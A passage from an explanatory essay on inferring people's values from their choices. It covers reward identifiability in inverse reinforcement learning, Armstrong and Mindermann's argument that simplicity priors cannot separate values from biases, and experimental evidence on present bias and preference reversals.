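A bigger practical worry, which Cao and colleagues raise, is that if the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the rewards. An error of 0.1 in the log-odds changes the estimate of L by 0.4 when half of A's later rewards fail to arrive, but by 4 when only one in twenty fails to arrive.

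An approaching end can serve as the second environment. Suppose everything stops after today, so that A's later reward never comes. An agent whose reward for A is 0 now and 10 later would then almost never choose A, while one whose reward for A is 5 now would choose it as often as before. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which we can infer all the rewards from such changes, again up to a constant, provided the rewards are the same at every date.

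If the rewards can change over time, behavior leaves one number undetermined for every state at every date. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the reward function that changes least often, or the one built from the fewest features. Their method takes the discount factor as given. A helper could use the method to predict what a patient agent would do, but the prediction would depend on the assumption that the agent's tastes rarely change or have a simple structure.

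### Setting one reward to zero

Economists often supply the missing numbers by assuming that one action has a reward of 0 in every state. Kang calls this assumption a normalization rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behavior that the model can fit. But whether the assumption is true matters a great deal to a helper who wants to correct impatience.

Suppose that exercising on Monday makes the woman fit on Tuesday, when the gym will be open for the last time. On Tuesday, her log-odds of exercising are 1 if she is fit and −1 if she is unfit. If going home has a reward of 0 whether or not she is fit, arriving fit is worth 1 more to her than arriving unfit, as in the earlier example of the closing gym. But she may also enjoy being fit, which adds 10 to her reward on Tuesday whether or not she exercises that day. Arriving fit is then worth 11 more, but her choices on Tuesday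 are the same.

Suppose that on Monday she gives Tuesday a weight of 0.5 and exercises 18 percent of the time (log-odds of −1.5). An observer who assumes that going home is always worth 0 will infer that Monday's workout has a reward of −2, because −2 + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5. A patient version of her would have log-odds of −2 + 1 = −1 and exercise 27 percent of the time. But if she gets the additional pleasure of 10, Monday's workout has a reward of −7, because −7 + 0.5 × 11 = −1.5. A patient version of her would then have log-odds of −7 + 11 = 4 and exercise 98 percent of the time.

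The convention leaves out a benefit that gives her a good reason to be patient. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another common convention, which sets the average reward in every state to 0. This has the same drawback, because it rules out rewards that make one state more pleasant than another no matter what the agent does there.

A wrong normalization can also distort predictions unrelated to patience. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, consider firms deciding whether to enter a market. Economists rarely know how much a firm can recover by selling its assets when it leaves, so they may set this amount to 0. Entering then looks less attractive than it is, so the estimated cost of entry comes out too low, or even negative, to fit the fact that firms entered. If the government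 then offers to pay a percentage of the entry cost, the model may predict an effect in the wrong direction.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how outside data can replace such an assumption. An earlier study of American farmland had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to 0. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland resale prices, which they treated as a measure of a field's value in each condition, and rejected the assumption that those costs were 0. When they simulated a higher cost of replanting crops, the model with the zeros and the model that used resale prices predicted responses in opposite directions.

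Resale prices measure the value of being in a state, which is the information the helper lacks. But they also depend on how buyers discount the future, so they may differ from what a field is worth to an unusually impatient owner. The woman at the gym can't sell her fitness, so it has no resale price.

Measurements of how good each state is would be more useful to the woman's helper. For medical decisions, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) suggests using records of how patients fared under standard care instead of assuming a reward of 0. The helper could similarly ask fit and unfit people how they feel on days when they don't exercise. The helper could then correct for her impatience if the answers measured what she cares about and she was similar to the people who gave them.

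### Predictions that do not need the rewards

Kalouptsidi and colleagues identify which predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the agent's behavior. An observer can make these predictions without knowing which of those reward functions is correct. The observer can always predict what the agent would do if someone added a known amount to the reward for an action. For example, if the log-odds of choosing A are −1, a bonus of 2 for choosing A would raise them to 1, so the agent would choose A 73 percent of the time, whether A's original reward comes now or later. The observer can also predict what the agent would do if one of its actions were no longer available, as long as the other actions still led to the same results.

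van der Laan and colleagues show that an observer can also calculate how much better one policy is than another by the agent's own standards. Potential shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting point, so the differences between policies stay the same. In the example, A is worth 1 less than B under both reward functions. A helper who thinks that the agent's discounting is part of its values needs nothing more than this. But the calculation uses the agent's own discount factor. If all times count equally, A is worth 4 more than B under the first reward function and 1 less under the second.

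Can an observer predict what the agent would do with a different discount factor? Kalouptsidi and colleagues give the condition in a footnote. Let F be the table of probabilities with which an action moves the agent from each state to each other state, let G be the same table for a reference action, and let I be the table for staying put. The prediction is identified only if

(I − γF)(I − γG)⁻¹

is the same at the old discount factor γ and the new one γ′. Call this common value M. Then I − γF = M(I − γG) and I − γ′F = M(I − γ′G). Subtracting one equation from the other gives F = MG, and putting this back into the first gives M = I. So F = G, which means that both actions lead to the same future. The agent's patience then makes no difference to its choice between them. Without further assumptions about rewards, an observer can therefore predict the behavior of a patient version of the agent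 only if it would be the same as the behavior of the impatient one.

Economists sometimes simulate changes in how much people discount the future. Kalouptsidi and colleagues mention a study of the LCD television market that considered what would happen if consumers ignored the future entirely. The results of such a simulation depend on both what people bought and what the researcher assumes about rewards.

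In the example with A and B, making the agent fully patient would have the same effect on its choice as giving it a bonus of 0.5L for choosing A. An observer can predict how the agent would respond to a bonus of any known size, but the agent's choices don't reveal L.

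## Does preferring the simplest explanation separate values from biases?

So far, every way of narrowing down the explanations has needed an assumption about the person or her circumstances, such as that news from a doctor doesn't change how a workout feels. Scientists use a more general rule, Occam's razor, to choose between theories that fit the same evidence: prefer the simplest. If it worked here, an observer wouldn't have to decide in advance what people want or which mistakes they make. The main claim of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that it doesn't work.

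### Measuring simplicity in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A million 9s have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million rolls of a fair die almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. Under a simplicity prior, an explanation whose shortest program is K bits long starts with a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves that probability.

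No-free-lunch theorems usually don't apply under a simplicity prior. Suppose a machine has printed ten 1s, and the next digit will be 0 or 1. If every sequence is equally likely, the ten 1s don't help predict the next digit, because as many sequences continue with a 0 as with a 1. But "print 1 forever" is a shorter program than "print ten 1s and then a 0", so a simplicity prior favors another 1.

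We might naturally expect a preference for simplicity to help here too, because a planner that returns one fixed policy whatever the rewards are looks contrived, and contrived theories usually take longer to write down.

### Three explanations that copy the behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann show that some contrived explanations are almost as short as any explanation can be. They describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π:

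- An indifferent planner returns π for every reward function, and the reward is 0 everywhere. This is the indifferent agent from the gym example.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. The woman at the gym would get 1 for buying the membership, 1 for then going home, and nothing for exercising.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

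By her own standards, everything she does is perfect if the greedy pair is right, but the worst possible choice if the anti-greedy pair is right. In the second case, a helper should stop her from doing whatever she is about to do.

These programs are all long, because each contains a complete copy of a human policy, π. But every other explanation must also produce π when its planner runs on its rewards. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, and the degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than that program.

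Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations. One runs a planner on a reward function. The other five turn a policy into an indifferent planner, turn a policy into a reward for obeying it, attach a zero reward, attach a greedy planner, and reverse the signs of the planner and the rewards together. All six are easy to write in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that remembers the best action so far. A language is "c-reasonable" if using these operations to convert any planner-reward pair into a degenerate or sign-reversed one adds at most c bits to the length of its description.

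Proposition 7 states that, in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits the policy. The proof starts with the shortest pair, which has K bits. Running its planner on its rewards gives π, and each degenerate pair can be built from π. By the definition of c, the result has at most K + c bits.

The proposition needs a reasonable language because someone could invent one in which the symbol "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes a billion symbols to write. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "reasonable". An object's complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

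### Reversing every sign

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the rewards changes a pair's complexity by at most c bits (Proposition 8). This bound applies to the patient bad planner and the perverse agent at the gym, because the second is the first with both signs reversed.

A simplicity prior can favor the perverse agent over the patient bad planner. The perverse agent's rewards are 1, 16 and −30, with one minus sign, while the patient bad planner's are −1, −16 and 30, with two. Their planners differ in whether they look for the "max" or the "min", and those words are equally long. If each character takes eight bits, the perverse agent's program is eight bits shorter, so the prior makes her 256 times as likely. Writing the numbers differently could reverse those odds.

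### What remains a conjecture

These propositions don't show that a simplicity prior would choose the wrong pair, because a degenerate pair within c bits of the shortest can still be much less likely. If c is 100, the shortest pair could be 2^100 times as likely as a degenerate one.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need Conjecture 9, in which they propose that a "reasonable" pair is considerably more complex than the shortest pair. A pair is "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgments about what people want and when they are irrational. They offer three arguments for the conjecture.

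Human irrationality is full of detail. In a well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A reasonable pair has to include this "anchoring" and specify how strong it is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People overlook how much information this takes because they judge each other's mistakes so easily. Social skills are similarly easy to use but hard to program.

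Another argument is that judgments about rationality depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values. A decomposition of someone's policy into values and biases therefore reflects the culture, personality and recent history of whoever made it, and the policy doesn't determine which judge to follow.

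The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's values from their behavior and have not found one.

An earlier draft treated the conjecture as a mathematical assumption. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer objected that the draft didn't justify this assumption, and that if the constant was large, an enormous number of pairs would count as among the simplest. The reviewer found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score, but the claim is still a conjecture.

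### Moving the discount function from values to planner

A simplicity prior may provide little basis for separating values from biases in time preference. Suppose someone chooses as if the weight of a reward halves with each step of delay. The table describes two programs that would produce those choices.

| | Impatient, plans well | Patient, plans badly |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Rewards R, with weight 0.5^t at delay t | Rewards R, with weight 1 at every delay |
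| Planner | Find the best plan using her own weights | Find the best plan using the weight 0.5^t |

Both programs contain the same rewards, the same search for a plan and the same formula 0.5^t. Only the position of the formula differs, so their lengths should be very close. Which one is shorter depends on what is built into the language. In a language whose standard planner uses the agent's own weights, the bad planner needs an extra instruction to override them. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the prior makes the impatient explanation about a million times as likely as the patient one. A psychologist who agreed with Pigou might instead design a language whose standard planner shrinks distant rewards. The impatient explanation would then need an instruction to switch the shrinking off, and the prior could make the patient explanation a million times as likely.

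The choice of language matters less when theories make different predictions. Suppose a language makes the description of a false theory 20 bits shorter than that of the true one, but the false theory gives each new observation only half the probability that the true theory does. Twenty observations then cancel the false theory's advantage. The two explanations in the table give every observation the same probability, so more observations can't cancel an advantage that the language gives to one of them.

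Simplicity is more useful for finding which weights fit. In the earlier example, the gym closes for good after Wednesday, and an unfit woman's log-odds of exercising that day are −1. Arriving fit on Wednesday is worth 1 more to her than arriving unfit. If her log-odds on Tuesday are −0.5, Tuesday's workout has a reward of −0.5 − βδ. This equals Wednesday's reward of −1 only if βδ = 0.5. Any other value requires separate rewards for the two days, which takes a longer program, so a simplicity prior would tend to favor 0.5. She might really dislike Tuesdays, but without evidence of that, 0.5 is a sensible guess. Even if the guess is right, the observer can't tell whether she values tomorrow half as much as today or misjudges it.

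### Would the same argument defeat physics?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This has the same form as applying a planner to a reward function to get a policy, and it has degenerate solutions too. In one, the universe began as an empty void, and the only law is that E happens. In another, the initial conditions already contain all of E, and the laws do nothing.

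These explanations are only slightly longer than the shortest one, because they can use the shortest one to generate E. The real laws are also complicated, and physicists haven't finished finding them. If these points show that Occam's razor can't find a person's values, they should also show that it can't find the laws of physics, a conclusion few philosophers of science would accept. The choice of laws matters for questions about what might have been, such as whether there would have been a nuclear war if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the only law is that E happens, publishing the codes would have made no difference.

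Kokotajlo then stated the opposite of Conjecture 9, the "Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis", which says that the pair people would endorse is the simplest way to generate the policy. This is consistent with Proposition 7. A degenerate pair contains a program for the policy, and the shortest such program might consist of the right planner, the right rewards and an instruction to run the planner on the rewards. Every degenerate pair would then contain the right pair plus something extra, and a search that started with the shortest programs would find the right pair first.

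Kokotajlo thought that the three arguments for Conjecture 9 did little to weaken this hypothesis. The right pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy, because a brain is complicated and so is any program that reproduces its behavior. The right pair can also contain more information than the policy without being more complex. Every program contains information that its output lacks, such as which of several possible methods it uses, yet the output's complexity is defined as the length of the shortest program that produces it. The long search for a simple method also resembles the history of physics, where nobody has tried every possible theory in order of length either.

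Armstrong answered by comparing the pairs to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one, the file with two pictures must be larger unless the second picture follows easily from the first. The first picture is the policy, and the second is a record of how far the person falls short of her own goals in every situation. A reasonable pair contains both, while in a degenerate pair the second picture is trivial because the person never makes a mistake or makes the same mistake at every step.

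Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the conclusion, because if the right pair is the shortest program for the policy, the record of mistakes does follow from the policy. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but said the derivation would have to be simple, and that the failure to find one so far was evidence against it.

One simple recipe for separating values from biases is to find the shortest program that generates a person's policy and then read the person's mistakes off it. Nobody has been able to try this, because no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of that shortest program. Philosophers and economists have failed to find a different recipe, but that is weak evidence about whether this one would work.

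Armstrong's other answers are stronger. Excluding the three degenerate pairs takes only two bits of information, but other pairs that are almost as bad would then take their place. An observer who excluded all of those too would have defined the right pair by hand. Armstrong also argued that physicists with unlimited data and computing power could finish their work, since they want to know what happens in the world and what would happen under other conditions. An observer with the same resources would know a person's complete policy but would still have to decide which parts of it were mistakes.

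A commenter pointed out another difference from physics. The same laws turn each state of the universe into the next, so its history contains a huge number of examples of what the laws do. A planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, and an observer sees only one policy and never the reward function. An experimenter could add known rewards, for instance by paying the woman to exercise, but the impatient woman and the patient bad planner would respond identically to every payment.

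### Does the simplest description contain a reward function?

Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post noted that predicting a person's behavior doesn't require a planner or a reward function, so the shortest program that predicts it may contain neither. The commenter would be "astonished" if people really had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximize. The commenter also argued that if a large number N of decompositions have about the same complexity, the chance that the right one is the shortest is only about 1/N. Kokotajlo replied that adding a pointless twist to a theory also leaves it about as simple, yet nobody concludes that scientists are likely to choose the twisted version.

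Researchers disagree about whether reward functions make behavior simpler to describe. Rawat and Rust quote Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2000 that a reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. This is plausible for a chess player, since "wants to win and thinks five moves ahead" is much shorter than a list of the player's move in every position.

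*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) takes the opposite view, proposing that people in general act by completing patterns they have learned. It compares reward functions to the epicycles that Ptolemy's astronomy used to fit the motions of the planets. Modelers find it very hard to choose one reward function that works across many studies, and they have to supply people's tastes from outside the reward-based theory. People acquire a preference for electronic dance music over 16th-century Mongolian folk music, for example, from what they hear and what others around them like.

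*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* suggests measuring an agent's "telos", defined as the complexity of the agent's behavior minus the complexity of the simplest utility function corresponding to it. A chess program would have a large telos. A person whose behavior came from many separate habits might have very little, because describing her goals would take about as much space as describing her habits.

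Kokotajlo also suspected that the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis was false. He expected that better theories of the mind would describe many components, and that people would then argue about which ones an AI should respect and which it should improve on. His practical conclusion was therefore close to Armstrong and Mindermann's. There is no good reason to trust that the simplest explanation gets people's values right, although Armstrong and Mindermann haven't proved that it gets them wrong.

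Simplicity can still be useful for judging motives. Kokotajlo described a person who gives little to charity, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. She may care deeply about the poor and have a separate excuse for each of these choices, or she may just want to look as if she cares. Most people would prefer the second explanation because it needs no excuses. Similarly, if the woman at the gym needed a new excuse for every missed workout, an observer might reasonably conclude that she doesn't care much about her health. But if she is patient and plans badly, one rule, which shrinks distant rewards, explains all her missed workouts, and the same rule explains them if she is impatient.

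### Counting running time

Kokotajlo thought a "speed prior", which favors programs that are fast as well as short, might suit a finite mind better. A very short program could simulate an entire universe until someone in it happened to write down the woman's policy, and a prior based only on length might give that program more weight than a description of her brain.

Penalizing slow programs seems to count against the greedy pair as well. To choose between ten actions, the greedy planner has to check whether each one is the action π would take, and each check requires running π again. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add the running time, or its logarithm, to the program's length.

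Their Proposition 10 shows that neither measure removes the problem. The indifferent planner runs π once and doesn't use the rewards, so it is about as fast as the policy. The greedy and anti-greedy planners can be almost as fast if they can read the program that calculates the rewards. They check whether that program just tests for obedience to π, and if so, they run π once and copy its action. Kokotajlo could still reply that the right pair might score best on such a measure. But a speed prior wouldn't help with discounting, because the impatient woman and the patient bad planner do the same calculation in the same time.

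Limiting only the complexity of the rewards doesn't work either, because the indifferent planner's rewards are already as simple as possible. Limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy pair. Some people have therefore suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the rewards should be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that someone could use a simple rule to split the possible situations into two groups, then use the indifferent pair for one group and the greedy pair for the other. They add that most such proposals come from a wish to avoid the theorem rather than from an understanding of planners and rewards.

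The rule would also give strange results about patience. Suppose a woman's tastes take 1,000 bits to describe, her planner takes 900, and the discounting formula takes 20. Putting the formula in the planner makes the two parts more nearly equal, so her impatience counts as a mistake. If her tastes took only 800 bits, the formula would belong with her values. Whether skipping the gym counts as a mistake could then depend on how many bits it takes to describe her unrelated tastes.

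### Defining goals by how well someone achieves them

Another approach starts by defining what it means to have a goal. Google DeepMind (2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A woman who wouldn't buy a gym membership if the gym had closed for good meets this condition. But the test depends only on her policy, so it gives the same result whether she is a naive discounter or a patient person who plans badly.

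*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2024) adapts a framework from IRL to measure how far a system's behavior is directed at a goal. The measure works with a known utility function or with a class of candidates. An observer applying it to the woman at the gym would have to choose whether the candidates included utility functions that discount the future.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, disagrees more directly with Armstrong and Mindermann. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy accepts that any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following that exact policy, but argues that behavior can still reveal an agent's goals. Kosoy proposes scoring each utility function by how rarely a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well as the agent's. If only one in 1,024 would, the function gets log₂ 1,024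 = 10 bits. The observer then subtracts the function's complexity and favors the function with the highest resulting score.

This handles two of the degenerate pairs. If every reward is 0, all policies do equally well, so the reward function gets no credit. If following π has a reward of −1, no policy does worse than π, so that function gets no credit either.

The reward of 1 for obedience is harder to exclude. Suppose a person makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and a program of 300 bits reproduces all of them. If the random policies toss a coin at each choice, only one in 2^1000 matches hers. Rewarding obedience then gains 1,000 bits and takes little more than 300 to describe, so its score is nearly 700. The remedy is to draw the random policies from a simplicity prior, as *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* suggests for a related measure. Her policy then turns up with a probability of about 2^(−300),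 so rewarding obedience gains about 300 bits but takes slightly more than that to describe, and its score falls just below zero. A real goal can score higher. If it takes 50 bits to describe, and pursuing it as well as she does requires a planner of another 150 bits, it could gain 200 bits and score 150.

This improves on measuring the length of the whole explanation, and it could separate impatient values from an impatient planner. Suppose someone faces the earlier choice between A, which gives a reward of 10 at the next step, and B, which gives 6 now. She faces it 20 times and always takes B. If she values the next step half as much as the present, A is worth 5 to her and she has done as well as possible. Someone choosing by coin toss would do as well only about once in a million tries, so this explanation scores 20 bits. If she values both steps equally, she has done as badly as possible,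 and the explanation scores zero. If the random policies are drawn from a simplicity prior instead, the gap is smaller because "always take B" is a short program, but impatient values still score higher.

However, the measure favors them because it assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Someone who makes the same mistake every time will look as if she wanted the result. In the gym example, buying a membership and going home is the worst of the three options under the patient bad planner's rewards but the best under the perverse agent's, so on this behavior alone the measure favors the perverse agent. Her other behavior would presumably count against that explanation, since she usually avoids pain and looks after herself. But if a bias affects most of her decisions about the future, the measure might still mistake it for a preference.

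The penalty for complexity can also favor a crude goal over a subtle one. Ordinary behavior might promote certain chemical states in people's brains about as well as it promotes the kind of happiness they would want on reflection. If the chemical states are easier to describe, the explanation that treats them as the goal gets the higher score.

Kosoy attributes most human irrationality to noise, limited information and computing power, and errors that would disappear under better conditions. One reason for this view is that people tend to change their behavior when they learn that it is irrational. This suggests a way to find some planning mistakes. If a woman starts exercising as soon as someone points out that she has been undervaluing next year, and keeps it up, then patient values may explain her behavior before and after the change better than impatient ones. But another woman may hear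 the same explanation, agree with it and still not exercise. She may not care about next year, or the explanation may have failed to correct the way she plans.

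## Do preference reversals and demand for commitment reveal present bias?

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler described people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Abbring and colleagues call such preference reversals the defining feature of present bias. Their method could barely distinguish present bias (β) from long-run discounting (δ).

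The apple choices are promising evidence because the observer doesn't need to know how much anyone likes apples. Suppose two apples are b times as good as one. If a quasi-hyperbolic discounter takes one apple today over two tomorrow, βδb is less than 1. If she prefers the two apples when both dates are a year later, δb is more than 1. So β must be less than 1, whatever b is. An exponential discounter would make the same choice both times.

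People also show this pattern with rewards they consume on the spot. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture notes, describes an experiment in which 60 percent of thirsty people chose juice now over twice as much in five minutes. When the smaller amount would come in 20 minutes and the larger in 25, only 30 percent chose the smaller.

The apple argument assumes that she plans well, expects every apple to arrive, and will like apples as much next year as she does today. It also doesn't show that she changes her mind, because she answers both questions on the same day.

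### Which reversals involve a change of mind?

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Stationarity: adding the same delay to both options never changes her choice between them.
- Time invariance: she makes the same choice between "now" and "next week" whichever week someone asks her.
- Time consistency: her choice between two options with fixed dates stays the same as the dates approach.

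Three questions can test stationarity, time invariance and time consistency. Today, an experimenter asks a participant how much she would need next week to give up $100 now (answer A), and how much she would need in five weeks to give up $100 in four weeks (answer B). Four weeks later, the experimenter asks the first question again (answer C). Stationarity means that A = B, time invariance that A = C, and time consistency that B = C. Any two of these equations imply the third.

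The choices in Thaler's apple example violate stationarity. They imply a change of mind only if time invariance also holds, so that when the year is up the chooser will take the single apple, as she would today. If she is hungry now but expects to be well fed next year, she may still be willing to wait for the two apples then. Strotz's birthday champagne is a similar case. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a standard for preferences, but stationarity has none.

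Halevy put the three questions to first-year economics students in Canada, who chose between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. Some received what they chose. The 117 students in the main analysis divided as follows.

| Properties that the choices satisfied | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
| Only stationarity | 25 |
| Only time consistency | 15 |
| Only time invariance | 12 |
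| None | 24 |

A researcher who asked only the two questions on the first day would have found reversals in 51 students. But four weeks later, 15 of those students kept to their original choice, and 25 who had shown no reversal changed their minds. Only 3 of the 117 students fitted the textbook account, in which someone is more patient about the future than about the present, stays that way, and therefore changes her mind. Of the 61 students who changed their minds, 37 became less patient, which is not significantly more than half.

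Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with discounting. On at least one of the two days, 25 students took the immediate $100 over every later amount, and only 4 of them gave the same answers on both days. Halevy suggests such students may have been short of cash. Others may have doubted at first that the later payments would arrive. A student who thinks the experimenter may disappear within a month, but trusts an experimenter who is still there after four weeks, will violate stationarity without changing her mind.

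### How new information can look like present bias

Food and work may be better tests, since people can't borrow or save them as easily as money. In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, and about half chose a healthy one. A week later, they unexpectedly let people choose again, and only about 20 percent did so.

Far more people switched to the unhealthy snack than to the healthy one. If people's tastes simply varied from day to day, we might expect about as many switches in each direction. The imbalance looks like strong evidence of present bias, and many economists have treated it that way.

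Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with no present bias could produce the same result. Suppose everyone has a 20 percent chance of feeling overfed on the day they eat the snack, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone ordering in advance, who doesn't yet know how she will feel, should choose the healthy snack because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. When the day comes, she will probably want the unhealthy one.

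Suppose also that 62 percent of people know a week ahead how they will feel on the day and 38 percent don't. Everyone in the second group orders the healthy snack, and so does a fifth of the first group, so about 50 percent of people order it in total. On the day, only 20 percent want it. About 30 percent of people switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

Strack and Taubinsky's Theorem 1 shows that an observer can rule out a time-consistent person with correct beliefs only if there are two options that she ranks one way in advance and the opposite way on every later occasion. This is true even if the observer knows exactly how she ranked every option in advance and how often she has each possible ranking later. The theorem covers choices between two options, and choices along a scale, such as how much of a job to do today, where a person has one favorite amount and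 likes other amounts less the further they are from it. If she plans to do half of a job today, for instance, she would always have to end up doing less than half. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study that has found such a complete reversal.

The case of two options shows why the theorem holds. If she still wants the healthy snack on a fraction p of days, her advance order makes sense without present bias as long as the snack matters more than (1 − p)/p times as much on those days as on the others. If p is 20 percent, it has to matter more than 4 times as much, which is believable, but if p is 1 percent, it has to matter more than 99 times as much, which is not believable for a snack. So under the theorem, a near-complete reversal could still be strong evidence of present bias, though not proof.

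Some evidence suggests that people's circumstances matter a lot. In another study of food choice, researchers measured the same people's reversals twice. The correlations were between 0.2 and 0.33, so lasting differences between people explained only 4 to 11 percent of the variation. The rest presumably came from things that change between occasions, such as hunger.

### Putting off work

*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) tested for present bias using tedious work instead of money. Students at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows in the video game Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, they divided them again, without seeing their earlier answers. The experimenters then picked one of these decisions at random, and the student had to follow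 it. Everyone who finished received $100 in the seventh week, so nobody could earn more by working sooner or later.

The 80 students in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week when they planned ahead, but only 24.1 when that week arrived. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at 0.89 for work and 0.97 for the same students' choices about money. A student's β for work barely predicted their β for money. If β measured a general attitude to the present, the two should have been related, unless choices about money measure something else.

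However, β = 0.89 is the right estimate only under an assumption about what the students learned between the two decisions. Suppose a student has no present bias and must divide 50 tasks between two weeks. The unpleasantness of a week's tasks grows with the square of their number. When she plans ahead, she expects both weeks to be equally busy and assigns 25 tasks to each. When the first week arrives, she learns whether the second will be quiet, making work half as unpleasant as in the first, or hectic, making it one and a half times as unpleasant. She does about 17 tasks in the first week if the second will be quiet and 30 if it will be hectic. The average is about 23, fewer than the 25 she planned, so she looks present-biased.

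If she had learned the same things about this week instead, she would have done 33 tasks in a quiet week and 20 in a hectic one. Her average would then be 27, and she would appear to like getting work over with.

Strack and Taubinsky do a similar calculation for someone who plans to do half the work at the earlier date and does 45 percent on average. Depending on what she learns and how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant, her β could be anything from 0.15 to 8.17. For the data of Augenblick and colleagues, they conclude that the average β could be between 0.66 and 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates. A β above 1 would mean that people care less about the present than about the future.

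Halevy also objects that the students planned in the laboratory but made their later choices online, so the setting may have affected how much work they were willing to do.

Other experiments suggest that measured present bias depends heavily on small details of the design. *How Soon Is Now?* estimates β for money at between 0.90 and 0.92, but only when people received the immediate payment right after the experiment rather than later the same day. Immediacy can't be the whole explanation, though, because Augenblick and colleagues also paid cash on the spot. Reddinger (2025) compared choices about work made two days ahead with choices made just before it, and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to take effect. Experiments that pick one of many choices at random may therefore underestimate present bias.

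Strack and Taubinsky still give this evidence some weight. In most studies, people revise their plans toward whatever is more immediately gratifying, and it would be a strange coincidence if new information always pushed them that way. Selective reporting of studies that find present bias could contribute to this pattern, but a meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer suggests that it is modest in experiments on work.

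### Using money to measure changes of mind

The snack example works because rare days can matter more than ordinary ones. An experimenter can account for this by asking how much money people would give up for the snack they prefer. Suppose someone would give up $1 in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would give up $5 for the healthy snack 20 percent of the time, and $1 for the unhealthy snack 80 percent of the time. On average, the healthy snack is then worth only 20 cents more to her. If she were time-consistent and had foreseen how she might feel, the average would still be $1.

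Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this idea to measure β for work. They asked people how much work they would do for various payments, which always arrived later. If someone with β = 0.8 would do an hour's work for $10 when deciding in advance, they would ask for $12.50 on average when the work was about to start.

This method needs an exclusion restriction, like the doctor's news in the gym example. Being hungry or busy must not change how much a future dollar is worth to her. That assumption seems reasonable for small sums paid much later, and with it the experimenter can calculate β exactly.

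But the calculation also assumes that her beliefs are correct. If she underestimates in advance how tedious the work will be, she will raise her price on the day even if she has no present bias. Strack and Taubinsky count such optimism as a violation of time consistency, so a study can find that someone is time-inconsistent without establishing that β is below 1.

### Waiting until the deadline

Many people file their taxes or pay their fines at the last minute. This may also reflect present bias, but a patient person may wait too, hoping that tomorrow will be more convenient. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) ask what an observer can learn from when people complete a task.

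Suppose two people must each pay a parking fine on Monday or Tuesday, or suffer a penalty of 10 on Wednesday. On each day, paying is equally likely to be a small, medium or large nuisance. The first person has no present bias, and for her these nuisances are 1, 8 and 12. The second has β = 0.5, and for her they are 1, 4 and 12. Both have δ = 1.

On Tuesday, the consistent person pays if the nuisance is less than 10. The present-biased person counts the penalty as only 5, so she pays if the nuisance is less than 5. Each therefore pays two-thirds of the time. On Monday, the consistent person expects a loss of (1 + 8 + 10)/3, or about 6.3, from waiting, so she pays only if the nuisance is small. The present-biased person expects a loss of (1 + 4 + 10)/3 = 5, which she counts as 2.5, so she also pays only if the nuisance is small. An observer who sees only when they pay can't tell them apart.

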